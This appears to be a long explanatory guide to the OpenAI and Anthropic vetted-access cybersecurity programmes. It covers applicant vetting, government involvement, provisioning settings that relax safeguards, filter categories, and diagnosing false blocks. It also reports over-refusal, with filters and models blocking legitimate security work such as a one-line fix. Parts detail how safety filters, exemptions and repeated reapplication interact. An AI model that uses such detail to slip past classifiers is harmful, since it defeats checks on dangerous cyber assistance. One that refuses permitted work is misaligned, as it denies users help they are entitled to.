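Neither company's programme guide gives an error rate, so all the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 10,000 people apply, 100 of them are malicious, and reviewers judge 95% of each group correctly. The reviewers let in 5 malicious applicants and reject 495 honest ones. About five in every six people they reject are honest, because honest applicants far outnumber malicious ones.

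The results change with the strictness of the review and the share of attackers among the applicants:

| Invented scenario, 10,000 applicants | Malicious applicants admitted | Honest applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient review: stops 80% of malicious applicants, rejects 1% of honest ones | 20 | 99 |
| Original example: stops 95%, rejects 5% | 5 | 495 |
| Strict review: stops 99%, rejects 20% | 1 | 1,980 |
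| Original review, but 10% of applicants are malicious | 50 | 450 |

The original review keeps out 15 more attackers than the lenient one but turns away 396 more honest people, about 26 for each additional attacker. The strict review keeps out only 4 more attackers than the original and turns away another 1,485 honest people, about 371 for each. Whether the strict review is worth it depends on what one attacker could do with the access. It would be hard to justify for help with reading malware, but could be reasonable for help with attacking a power grid. This is a good reason to vet each tier differently, as both companies do.

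The example counts applications rather than users. If one of the five malicious applicants is a company that gets Red Team Access, up to 75 people could gain access through it.

It also assumes that everyone applies once. If a malicious applicant has a 5% chance of approval each time, and reviewers judge each application without regard to earlier ones, the chance of at least one approval in ten attempts is about 40%. With a seven-day wait after each rejection, ten attempts would take a little over two months. Real reviewers should do better, since they can compare a new application with the old ones. OpenAI's general verification rules also let a person verify only one account or organisation, which makes repeated attempts under one name harder.

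Reapplying helps some honest applicants much more than others. Someone rejected for a blurry photo can take a better one, but a researcher rejected for lacking a professional record will probably have the same record a week later.

### Independent researchers, students and unsupported regions

Critics of selective access worry about how much influence it gives AI companies over the security business. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that an advantage in cybersecurity used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models. If that access depends on credentials, established firms have an advantage because they already have the audits, accreditations and client references.

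Independent researchers have the clearest complaint. A bug bounty hunter with a ten-year record can't apply alone for Red Team Access, the tier for exploit development, although bug hunters sometimes need a working exploit to convince the software's owner. A researcher who owns a small company may be able to apply through it, since one recent CVE credit in the company's name is enough evidence for a testing firm. If the credit is in the researcher's name instead, the company may need two certified testers, which a one-person business can't have.

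Students can apply individually for Defense Access, and universities can apply as organisations. But students usually have less security work to describe, and they have to pay for a subscription. Daybreak adds the cost of a hardware key and excludes anyone under 18.

Approval also depends on location, because OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and won't approve accounts where it is unavailable. In the forum thread *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, an applicant from Saudi Arabia reported trying to verify their identity about ten times with an identity card and a passport. OpenAI lists Saudi Arabia among the countries where customers can use its API, but Daybreak may be available in fewer places. It is unclear from the thread whether the region, the documents or a software fault caused the problem.

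The companies can reply that individuals can still get access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI planned to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and said it wanted its tools to be "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse". AppSec Santa's quick approval fits that reply, at least for defensive work. People who evaluate the models themselves have separate arrangements.

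Neither company's guide explains why individuals can't apply for the offensive tiers, but the required controls suggest a reason. Someone who works alone has no employer to run a background check, manage the laptop or approve a test in advance. OpenAI has also warned individual members that their more permissive accounts may attract attackers. These are fair reasons to worry about stolen or unsupervised access, but much weaker reasons to think that an independent researcher's work is less legitimate than a firm's. A rule that admits only organisations doesn't separate the two concerns.

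OpenAI has made exceptions to let some individuals use Daybreak Red, so it considers the risk acceptable in some cases. But nobody can apply for an exception, which presumably favours people the company already knows.

### The US government's part

The US government helps Anthropic review applicants for one tier of exemptions. Separately, it has had a say in which companies can use new models before their general release.

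Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the government. Members of Project Glasswing, the selective programme through which Anthropic first offered its Mythos models in April, will move into this tier, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The government may know things that Anthropic can't easily find out, such as whether a testing team really works on a power grid or has links to a hostile state. But Anthropic's instructions don't name the agency, state whether it can veto an applicant, or give separate rules for operators outside the United States.

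The "trusted partner" list concerns early access to models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that an executive order in June set out a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days with an advanced model before releasing it to "other trusted partners". A company on the list could use a new model early but might still face the ordinary filters.

On June 26, before officials had finished writing the framework, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI complied but objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term norm. The same day, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, two weeks after ordering the company to block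 foreign nationals from it.

People involved disagree about how much control the government has. According to a repost of CNBC's story *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company that has just seen a rival's model blocked may treat a request as an order. The 20 approved customers suggest that the government's role was not purely advisory, at least in that case.

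The administration finished the framework in August but kept it private. Companies it hadn't invited to the briefings didn't know the contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was unclear who would count as a trusted partner, or whether foreign governments could qualify. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added that various officials would carry out reviews, rather than a single office. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described a place on the list as highly sought after.

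Critics objected to the government's discretion and its secrecy. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that appointees were choosing companies one by one without a law or oversight. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that officials could use such broad discretion against particular companies (*Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*). Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secret rules help large companies, because those companies had seen the framework while open-source developers had mostly been left out.

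The order classifies the tests that measure a model's hacking ability, and there is a case for that secrecy because publishing the tests could help attackers. That doesn't explain why the requirements for trusted partners must also be secret. Anthropic publishes a list of the evidence it wants from red teams without revealing how its filters work. A firm that Anthropic rejects can read that list and try again in a week, while a company left off the government's list of trusted partners has no published standard to meet.

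## Making an approval take effect on each request

A new Daybreak approval usually changes nothing at first, because OpenAI leaves the controls off until someone at the approved firm turns them on for particular people or projects. Anthropic works the same way on most of its products, but it turns CVP access on automatically for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. On a Team plan, every user gets access, whether or not they do security work.

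These technical steps, called provisioning, help prevent exemptions from applying too broadly. One company account may carry requests from a red team, from ordinary programmers and from a public chatbot, and only the red team's requests should get relaxed filters. OpenAI used to handle this at the level of the whole organisation. In an earlier help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, it told customers to keep a separate organisation or workspace for security work if their main one served outside users. Switches for individual projects now let a firm keep everything in one account, but they also add settings that the firm could get wrong.

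### From the organisation to the single request

An approval is a record about an organisation. Each request comes with a key or a login, a model name and perhaps some settings, which the provider's software has to match to the approval. If the software can't match them, the request gets the ordinary safeguards or an error.

The table gives the main rule at each link. An endpoint is the address a program sends its requests to, Codex is OpenAI's programming tool, and Claude Console is where Anthropic's API customers manage their accounts.

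| Link | Daybreak | CVP |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | One approval covers a firm's API organisation and its ChatGPT and Codex workspace | One approval covers one Anthropic organisation; a firm's Claude and Claude Console accounts count as two |
| Project or workspace | An API organisation owner turns Daybreak on for a named project, never the default one | A Console admin assigns the tier to a workspace, never the default one |
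| User role | For ChatGPT and Codex logins, a workspace owner turns Daybreak on for a role | On Enterprise plans, an owner assigns the tier to a custom role; built-in roles don't work |
| Credential | The API key must come from the enabled project | In the Console, Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days; the higher tiers need API keys turned off |
| Model | The model must support reduced refusals at the approved tier | Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or later |
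| Endpoint | The Responses API; the older Chat Completions endpoint doesn't work for GPT-6.1 Terra or Daybreak Red's cyber models | No separate rule |
| Request setting | `access_programs.cyber` in the API, or a Daybreak switch in Codex | None; the workspace or role decides |
| Client version | For the switch: Codex app 26.908.40834 with a ChatGPT login, 26.1013.0 with an API key; command-line version 0.163.0 | No separate rule |
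| Cloud platform | Amazon Bedrock, with a separate request to AWS | Several platforms, each with its own steps |

Anthropic applies the exemption to a whole workspace, so engineers using that workspace don't have to remember to add anything to each request. But the exemption also covers any customer-facing program that somebody later adds to the workspace. OpenAI's request setting lets one project send some requests with relaxed safeguards and others without.

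Neither company allows the exemption in the default project or workspace, probably because requests go there when nobody specifies another, so an exemption would cover traffic nobody had considered.

At OpenAI, only an owner of the whole API organisation, not a project owner, can turn Daybreak on for a project. A change takes up to about 15 minutes to reach an API project and about 10 minutes to reach a workspace, so an engineer who tests immediately may get a refusal even though the setup is correct. The API and the workspace have separate controls, so the same engineer may get fewer refusals when a program calls the API but ordinary safeguards when they log in to Codex through ChatGPT.

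For ChatGPT and Codex logins, OpenAI advises the workspace owner to turn Daybreak off in the default settings, then turn it on for a chosen role. This limits access to people with that role, so a new security analyst who lacks it gets the ordinary safeguards. Even after the owner assigns the role, the analyst has to switch Daybreak on in Codex before making a request.

An OpenAI API key belongs to one project, so if a firm moves a program to the enabled project but keeps using the old key, the program will still be blocked. Anthropic's instructions on API keys don't quite match. Its application checklist asks red teams to declare that they replace API keys at least every seven days, while its Console instructions require Red Team workspaces to have API keys turned off. A firm that reads only the checklist could build a system for replacing keys and then find that its workspace stays inactive.

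When the Defense Access rules tighten on December 15, a workspace that uses seven-day keys will no longer meet the requirements. Anthropic recommends moving to Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through a login system the organisation already trusts and gets a short-lived credential.

The user's program must name the model and the tier separately, so choosing `daybreak_red` in a request doesn't switch the user to a cyber model. According to OpenAI, a request to GPT-6 Sol must use `daybreak_blue` even if the firm has Red approval. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval and, by default, a list of the internet addresses from which the firm will call it.

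The organisation's approval can also change what an individual user gets. OpenAI says in the newest version of its overview that a user with Blue can still get reduced refusals on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Astra if the organisation has Red approval. Two analysts with the same tier, model and request could get different answers because only one of their employers has Red approval.

Firms also have to keep up with changes to the instructions. In August, OpenAI told administrators to look for the Daybreak controls under "Limits" in the project settings, and to create a new key or refresh the old credentials after every change. The controls are now under "General", and the current instructions require a key from the enabled project, but not a new one each time. Staff following an internal guide written in August would have gone to the wrong menu by November. The current pages also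 contradict each other on one point. The onboarding guide says that people who sign in to Codex with an API key have no separate Daybreak control, while the troubleshooting page describes one and gives the version that introduced it.

### One engineer, four ways of calling GPT-6.1 Terra

Suppose a security firm has Daybreak Red approval, and one of its engineers is writing a program to check whether a known exploit works on the firm's own test server. The engineer chooses GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes as a fast, efficient model. OpenAI released it on October 26 for both the Responses API and Chat Completions, so either endpoint will accept an ordinary request.

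| Attempt | Project | Endpoint | `access_programs.cyber` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Default | Responses API | Set | No reduced refusals, because the default project can't have Daybreak |
| 2 | Enabled | Chat Completions | Not applicable | Standard safeguards |
| 3 | Enabled | Responses API | Left out | Standard safeguards |
| 4 | Enabled | Responses API | Set | Reduced refusals |

The firm's approval is the same in all four attempts. In the fourth, the engineer also needs a key from the enabled project, where an organisation owner must already have turned on Daybreak. According to OpenAI's help pages, the engineer needs to set `access_programs.cyber` explicitly for Terra, and the details are in a separate API guide. The GPT-6 Sol rule is a good reason to look up the value in that guide rather than guess it from the firm's tier.

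The first three mistakes are hard to notice. If the engineer tests the connection with a harmless request, such as summarising a log file, Terra will probably answer it under the standard safeguards too. The problem shows only when the program asks about the exploit, perhaps days later, and a refusal then looks like a judgement about the request. OpenAI warns that neither an ordinary answer nor Terra's presence in the model list confirms that Daybreak is on.

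The third attempt would have been more likely to succeed with an older model. Under OpenAI's earlier rule, a request without `access_programs.cyber` got the highest Daybreak tier available to it. OpenAI says that, starting with Terra, a request that omits the setting gets the standard safeguards. Software that relied on the old default could therefore lose its exemption when a programmer changes only the model's name.

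The new default causes more false blocks, but it is probably the better rule. Under the old one, a firm could send requests with relaxed safeguards even if no one had decided that those requests needed them. Now a programmer who forgets the setting gets a refusal, which is a reason to look for the cause. OpenAI could make the change easier to handle by stating in each API response which safeguards applied, since a refusal alone doesn't identify the missing setting.

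The same engineer could use Terra in Codex instead. With a ChatGPT login, the engineer needs the approved workspace, a role that includes Daybreak, a recent version of the app and the Daybreak switch turned on. In the command-line version, the engineer types `/daybreak` in an interactive session or passes `daybreak=true` when a script runs the tool. Some older models keep their previous Daybreak behaviour on versions without the switch, but Terra does not, so updating the model without updating the app can also remove the exemption.

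### When an extra administrator costs everyone access

In Claude Console, every organisation administrator counts towards the user limits on Anthropic's two higher tiers, even if they do no security work.

Suppose a testing firm has 70 testers with Red Team Access and 4 administrators who aren't testers, so it is using 74 of its 75 seats. The IT department then appoints 2 more administrators for unrelated projects, which brings the total to 76. According to Anthropic, every workspace loses CVP access until the organisation is back within its limit. All 70 testers therefore lose their exemption, and the person who appointed the administrators may not know that the firm is in the programme.

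The firm can fix this by removing one administrator or one tester, since 75 people are within the limit. Finding the cause is harder, because each tester sees blocks on work that was allowed the day before and will find nothing wrong with their own workspace, key or model. When several people lose access at once, the quickest check is the number of seats in use, which the Console shows.

Administrators take up a larger share of the seats in the smaller tier. An organisation with Specialized Access and 6 administrators who don't test has 19 of its 25 seats left for testers. If it also keeps a separate workspace for Defense Access, which has no default user limit, the phrase "every workspace" implies that going over the 25-seat limit would turn off that workspace too.

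Counting administrators makes some sense, since they can presumably give themselves access to any workspace. But it conflicts somewhat with the rule that only the named testing team may be added, because administrators outside that team still use up seats. Anthropic could enforce the same limit with less disruption by refusing to add the 76th person, though the present rule gives firms a strong reason to have few administrators.

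### How small errors add up

Each of these settings is easy to get right on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six of them matter for an OpenAI request: the organisation, the project, the key, the model, the endpoint and the request setting. If a firm gets each one right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.74

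About one in four setups would therefore fail. For 95% of setups to work, the firm would need to get each setting right about 99.1% of the time.

Errors in different settings are probably not independent. Someone who has never heard of the enabled project is likely to use the wrong key too, so errors tend to fall on the same setups, and more of the other setups work. If each setting is still right 95% of the time, the 74% figure is too low. But many users have more than six settings to get right, especially if they reach the model through a cloud platform.

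Some setups have more than one error, which makes them harder to repair. In the invented example, about one in eight failed setups has at least two. If a setup has both the wrong key and a missing request setting, replacing only the key produces the same refusal. The engineer may then conclude that the original key was correct and change it back. It is safer to check every setting in a fixed order and leave each correction in place.

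The example also helps in judging OpenAI's change of default. Under the old rule, omitting the request setting could not break a setup, so only five settings could go wrong and about 77% of setups would work, compared with about 74% when all six can go wrong. This is a small gain for a rule that relaxed the safeguards on every request that omitted the setting.

### Buying access through a cloud company

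Many firms use AI models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which already host their data and bill them. Firms that do this still need approval from OpenAI or Anthropic, and then have to link that approval to their account with the cloud provider.

| Platform | Exemption | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Daybreak | Get OpenAI's approval, then ask the AWS account team for access |
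| Amazon Bedrock | CVP | Have a data retention exemption, or wait for Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
| Claude Platform on AWS or on Google Cloud | CVP | Link the cloud account or project before applying, then turn on the tier for it |
| Google Cloud Agent Platform | CVP | Link each project, turn on the tier, accept a safety addendum, and turn on data sharing |
| Microsoft Foundry | CVP | Deploy a Claude model, link the subscription, apply, then turn on the tier |

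Daybreak works differently on Bedrock, where users select a tier by choosing a model. Blue users call `openai.gpt-daybreak-blue-5.6-sol`, and Red users call `openai.gpt-5.6-cyber`. A firm that moves a program from OpenAI's own API to Bedrock must therefore change the model name as well as the endpoint. It may also have to use an older model, since both names refer to the GPT-5.6 generation. When AWS (2026) announced the service in August, it was available only in the US East region in Northern Virginia, so firms that ran their other systems elsewhere had to send these requests to that region.

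Bedrock doesn't yet support the CVP's human review of flagged activity, and for now Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers that are exempt from its data retention rules. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations keep the stored data in cloud systems they control, should open the programme to more Bedrock customers. Claude Platform on AWS is a separate product without this restriction, so a firm using Claude through Amazon needs to know which of the two it has.

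Google Cloud Agent Platform has the most steps. The customer must turn on data sharing with Anthropic separately for each model and location, and repeat the setup for each project. A firm with three projects that each use two models in two locations would have to make 12 data-sharing settings. A mistake in this setup is easier to notice than a forgotten `access_programs.cyber`. If a model requires data sharing and the customer hasn't turned it on for that model's provider, Google Cloud rejects the request instead of passing it on with ordinary safeguards.

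On Microsoft Foundry, the customer has to deploy a Claude model before linking its Azure subscription. Anthropic asks for two Azure identifiers, one for the subscription and one for the "tenant", the organisation's directory of users. OpenAI names Bedrock as Daybreak's cloud route and gives no equivalent instructions for Foundry.

On all of these platforms, access to Mythos models starts later than the rest of the exemption, about five business days after CVP approval. Until then, a team can find Mythos unavailable even if it has set everything up correctly. Customers with a committed contract must also complete a form and accept an offer in the cloud company's marketplace.

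Some other companies that build products on Claude can pass on CVP access to their customers. Customers ask the company for an enrolment link and apply through it, but can get only Defense or Red Team Access.

### A setup check and a test request

OpenAI advises firms to check the approval, the saved settings, the key and the model in that order before they move any work to another project. A similar order suits both companies, because the later settings have no effect if the earlier ones are wrong:

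1. Compare the organisation that sends the request with the one named in the approval. Anthropic put the organisation's ID in its approval emails under the earlier programme, so that customers could match the two.
2. Check that the approved tier covers both the task and the model, including any separate approval the model needs.
3. Open the saved settings for the project, workspace or role, and confirm that the exemption is on. In Claude Console, also check the seat count and whether the page lists the workspace as active.
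4. Confirm that the user belongs to the right workspace or role. If a program sends the request, confirm that its key or other credential belongs there too.
5. Check the exact model name, the endpoint, the request setting and the version of the app.
6. On a cloud platform, check that the customer has linked this particular account or project and turned on the tier for it.
7. Wait at least 15 minutes after the last change to an OpenAI project, then send a direct test request.

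The test should use the same project, key, model and endpoint as the real work. Checking the list of available models is a poor substitute, because some Daybreak models work without appearing there and Terra appears even when Daybreak is off.

OpenAI suggests testing the access by asking the model for a demonstration exploit for a known flaw in React, to run only on the tester's own machine. If the access works, the model may build the exploit and show that it succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the patched one. If not, it may decline and offer a defensive check instead. This test is reasonable for a Red customer, but a Blue customer would learn very little from a refusal, since Blue doesn't cover exploit development. A Blue team would learn more by testing with a malware sample that the standard safeguards have already blocked.

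Red customers also can't tell from a single refusal whether the exemption is off or the model declined for other reasons. In the Responses API, they can check by sending the same request twice to a model that supports Daybreak, first with `access_programs.cyber` set to `standard` and then with the correct Daybreak value. If only the first attempt fails, the exemption is probably working. If both succeed, the request was too mild to test the exemption.

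Answers can vary by chance, so a firm may want to repeat the pair, but only a few times, because many risky-looking requests can trigger extra checks on the account. If both versions still fail after the firm has checked the whole list, the cause may be a block that correct settings don't remove. The firm should then send OpenAI's support staff the request ID, the time, the model name and the exact error, which they will ask for.

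## When an approved user is still blocked

Approved users can be refused even when their settings are correct. Anthropic warns CVP members that they may meet "some model refusals and classifier blocks for allowed security work", and OpenAI says that Daybreak "does not remove every safeguard". Anthropic tells blocked users to ask an administrator whether they have access, then check that they are in the right workspace and that the work falls within their tier. OpenAI tells customers to confirm which model and product they used, and to contact its support staff if a clearly defensive request still fails.

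Suppose the hospital has checked all of this and its malware analyst still can't get an answer. The request may be outside the tier, or it may have triggered a filter that the exemption doesn't cover. The model itself may have refused. The filter may also have lacked the information that shows the job is legitimate, or it may have misclassified the request.

### Work outside the tier

The boundary between tiers is least clear when a defender needs to prove that a flaw is real. Anthropic's Defense Access covers validating vulnerabilities but not developing exploits, and Daybreak Blue has a similar limit. But testers often validate a flaw by exploiting it. In a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, explains that an apparent flaw may be unreachable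 in practice or depend on a rare configuration, so it is almost impossible to confirm the danger without trying to reproduce it.

The hospital analyst might ask Claude whether the virus could get into the hospital's other computers. Comparing software versions, which counts as triage, may be enough to answer that. If it isn't, the analyst may need a program that breaks into them, and a filter may treat that as exploit development even though the purpose hasn't changed. This block is probably correct under the published tiers, so reporting it as an error won't help. The hospital could hire a testing firm with Red Team Access and approval for client work, or apply for that access itself if it has its own red team.

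The rules have also changed since some users joined. In an approval email of September 2, Anthropic told a customer that command-and-control infrastructure would stay blocked, along with ransomware and mass data theft. Attackers use this infrastructure to direct the machines they have infected, and red teams build their own for realistic drills. Anthropic's October list of activities banned in every tier doesn't name it, and Red Team Access now covers offensive tools. Red teams may therefore be allowed to build it now, but the list is incomplete, so a block could be either a mistake or the policy.

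### Filters that the exemption doesn't cover

Anthropic's API labels most filter blocks with a category, so developers can often tell when something other than the cybersecurity filter was responsible. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five:

- `cyber`, for help with hacking
- `bio`, for biological harm
- `frontier_llm`, for work that could help build competing AI models
- `reasoning_extraction`, for attempts to make the model print its internal reasoning
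- `general_harms`, for other areas of the usage policy

Ordinary security work can also trigger the filters that the CVP leaves on. A red team that tests an AI company's training systems might trigger `frontier_llm`. The `reasoning_extraction` filter is even easier to trigger by accident. A testing firm that wants a record for its client might tell its agent (a program that uses the model to carry out a long task) to keep a running log of the model's reasoning. Anthropic lists this kind of log as a common cause of blocks. The instruction may be in a system prompt or a tool description that the tester never sees. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the firm has to change the instruction, for example by asking for a summary of the agent's actions.

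Fallback routing can also take a user outside the exemption. The current CVP tiers start with Opus 5.5, so a request that falls back from it to Opus 4.8 is subject to the older model's ordinary safeguards. The tiers don't include Anthropic's Fable models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* tells people who use those models for cybersecurity to expect "high fallback rates".

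OpenAI applies extra automated checks even to the models it built for approved customers. It does this for any API model whose hacking ability it rates "High", as with GPT-5.6 Cyber, or "Critical", as with GPT-6 Cyber. If the checks detect enough suspicious activity, OpenAI may suspend the model for the whole organisation, including users who did nothing unusual. A customer can reduce that risk by sending a separate identifier for each user, so that OpenAI can suspend one person instead. Customers with zero data retention also face checks on individual requests, so they may see more blocks than other customers doing the same work.

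### Model refusals and missing authorisation

The model may still refuse after the company has relaxed the filters, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's test of advanced requests. OpenAI says approved users may also see a safety message when a request is "too ambiguous to safely complete". If the model refuses in writing, the user can reply with the missing facts, such as who owns the system and what the test covers. That may change the model's answer, but the user can't respond to a filter's block in the same way.

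Evidence of permission is easily lost in a long session. A penetration tester might paste in the client's letter of authorisation at the start, then have an agent try to get past a login page two hundred steps later. Anthropic's filters check everything the model reads, so that check may still include the letter. But software often summarises long conversations, and an agent may pass small jobs to subagents, which make separate model calls with their own instructions. The request that reaches the filter may then describe an attack on a login page without mentioning permission.

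Even the full letter is weak evidence, because anyone can write one. The company's approval doesn't tell the filter which targets are permitted either, because OpenAI says trusted access doesn't configure the "engagement scope", meaning the systems a tester may attack and the methods they may use. Repeating the scope in every subagent's instructions is still sensible, since it helps the model stay within the job, but the filter may block the request anyway.

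### How errors add up over a long session

Anthropic acknowledges that harmless security work can trigger the `cyber` category but doesn't give an error rate for it. Its billing rules suggest that the cybersecurity filter makes more mistakes than the `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction` filters. Anthropic charges for requests it blocks before any output in those three categories because they had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but it doesn't charge for `cyber` blocks at that stage.

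Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that the filters would reroute requests in "less than 5% of sessions", according to Boing Boing's *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you*. This figure includes correct blocks as well as mistakes, and Anthropic has since changed the filters. It is also an average across all users, most of whom rarely ask about exploits or viruses.

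Specialists can be blocked much more often than that average suggests. In the jailbreak experiment on Anthropic's filters, the filters wrongly flagged about 20% of one set of advanced biology questions, both before and after retraining. Security professionals may have a similar problem, because they routinely work with material that resembles an attack. An exemption should reduce these false blocks by relaxing some filters, but neither company says by how much in its help pages.

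Even a very low error rate matters when an agent does the work, because the agent usually sends a new request each time it runs a tool and reads the result. If the filter makes mistakes independently, with a chance *p* of a mistake on each request, the chance of at least one false block in *n* requests is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1% and a session of 500 requests, this is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. The table gives the share of sessions with at least one false block for some other invented rates and lengths:

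| Error rate per request | 50 requests | 500 requests | 2,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% | 18% |

A filter that wrongly blocks one request in a thousand would rarely interrupt someone who asks a few questions, but it would interrupt about two in five sessions of 500 requests. To reduce that to one session in twenty, the company would have to cut the filter's error rate to about one in ten thousand.

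False blocks probably come in clusters, because the text that triggered the filter stays in the conversation. At an error rate of 0.1%, a 500-request session has an average of 0.5 false blocks. If these come in runs of five, only about 10% of sessions have any, but those sessions are much harder to finish.

### Finding the cause of a block

OpenAI's API returns an error called `cyber_policy` when a cybersecurity check stops a request or limits access. Anthropic's API returns a filter block as a successful response with `refusal` as its `stop_reason`, the field that records why the answer ended. Software that checks only for errors will miss this block, and a blocked item in a batch has the status "succeeded". An agent running overnight could therefore leave gaps that nobody notices until morning.

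**The refusal category is a better guide than the stop reason for telling a filter block from a model refusal.** According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text, but in a billing guide for Fable 5, Anthropic says that both kinds produce the `refusal` stop reason. A named category such as `cyber` indicates a filter. A `refusal` without a category could have either cause, because Anthropic doesn't assign every refusal to a category.

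**The user should repeat a harmless test under the same settings** (account, project or workspace, model and endpoint) but in a new conversation, because the flagged request could trigger the filter again in the old one. Resending the blocked request to the same model usually produces another refusal, so it adds little information.

The hospital analyst could first ask Claude to explain a published report about the virus. If that works, the analyst could ask a harmless question about the blocked file, such as which programming language it uses. If only the second question is blocked, that suggests the file itself triggered the filter, rather than the question.

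Developers who use Anthropic's automatic fallback should turn it off for these tests. Once a conversation has fallen back, the API may send its later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour. A test could then seem to succeed because a different model answered it. The `model` field in the response shows which model answered.

| Result | What it shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
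| A named category | A filter stopped the request | Whether the filter was right |
| A `cyber_policy` error | An OpenAI cybersecurity check stopped the request or limited access | Which of the two happened |
| A written reply that declines | The model probably refused | Whether an output filter would have stopped a full answer |
| The harmless test works | The account and model can still answer | Whether the exemption is on, since the ordinary safeguards may allow the test too |
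| The harmless test fails | The problem is wider than the original request | Whether a setting, an account limit or a filter is responsible |
| A harmless question about the file fails | Something in the file probably triggers the filter | Which part of the file |
| The original request works on another day | The block wasn't permanent | Whether the company changed something or the result varied by chance |

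OpenAI asks blocked users for the request ID, time, model name, exact error, organisation and project IDs, and a short, redacted description of the task. It also asks whether they own the systems or have permission to test them. Customers shouldn't send passwords, private keys or the targets of an exploit unless OpenAI asks for them. Withholding these details protects the customer but can leave the reviewer with little to judge. If the customer has zero data retention, OpenAI presumably can't look up the original text either.

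An approved user who is still blocked can report the block. In its September email, Anthropic linked to a form for suspected false positives and promised that its staff would "review the specific block". In Claude's apps, users can choose "Send feedback". OpenAI directs approved users to its support staff, who also handle appeals from customers who want a seven-day limit on their access lifted early. Anthropic's email doesn't give a deadline for the review or guarantee that the block will be lifted, so a team with urgent work needs another way to finish it.

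### What blocked users have reported

Most of the detailed public accounts come from people who had no exemption when the block happened. Two describe blocks in Claude Code: Graham Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) and techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). bubbles.town reposted an account from a Codex user, and *Cyber blocks* is a thread on the forum of Cursor, a programming tool that offers Claude models. Together with AppSec Santa's case, that makes five, each resting on one person's word:

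| Account | Date | Product and model | Blocked task | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helton | April 2026 | Claude Code, model not named | Looking for patterns in new settings for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code | Came a few days later |
| AppSec Santa | About May 2026 | Claude Code, model not named | Understanding a worm's installation script | Came the same day |
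| bubbles.town | 2026, apparently before Daybreak got its name in August | Codex app, model not named | Writing a script to detect malware | Apparently none |
| *Cyber blocks* | Undated | Cursor, Opus 4.8 | Developing security software | None, and no way to apply through Cursor |
| techtipsy | November 2026 | Claude Code, model not named | Fixing security problems in the author's own product | Apparently never applied |

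Techtipsy's complaint and the forum complaint are about the ordinary filters, so they don't show how well exemptions work. In techtipsy's case, Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but the filter stopped Claude Code when the author went ahead with the fix. The author objected to the conditions for an exemption, including the wait, the identity check and the loss of any data retention exemption. In reply to the forum complaint, Cursor's staff said they were working on access and would offer it to Enterprise teams first.

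Some earlier complaints can't be about failed exemptions. PiunikaWeb (2026) covered a report filed on April 5 that Claude Code failed when it encountered security-related content in a codebase. Anthropic didn't launch the CVP until later that month, with Opus 4.7.

There is much less evidence from approved users. According to SC Media's summary of a report by The Register, users filed more than 30 complaints about Claude Code's policy blocks in April 2026. Some said the system didn't recognise their approved exemptions when they used the API. The cause could have been a fault at Anthropic or a setup mistake, such as using a different organisation's account.

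In July, InternetUA reported complaints from the security industry that models behaved inconsistently even after verification. The same request might get a full answer one day, a shortened one the next and a refusal on a third. This is the closest match to a user being wrongly blocked despite a correct setup, but the report gives no models, dates or examples to check.

Approved users have also reported better results. Besides AppSec Santa's case, Sunglasses' *Anthropic CVP — Run 1* (2026) describes an April 17 test of Opus 4.7 by a project with CVP approval. Claude answered two prompts, and the safeguards blocked a third, openly malicious one. This is what the programme should do, but two answered prompts are too few to estimate an error rate. A filter that blocked half of all legitimate requests would still let both through one time in four.

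Some teams respond to repeated refusals by moving the work to open models they run themselves, according to InternetUA. Paolo Stagno, the technical director of Crowdfense, told the outlet that his colleagues use the leading cloud models mainly for reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates) and use local systems to search for vulnerabilities and develop exploits. Crowdfense would have a reason to do this work locally even if filters were more accurate, because an unknown vulnerability can be worth millions of dollars and the company doesn't want the details to leave its own systems.

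## When access is withdrawn or missing in an emergency

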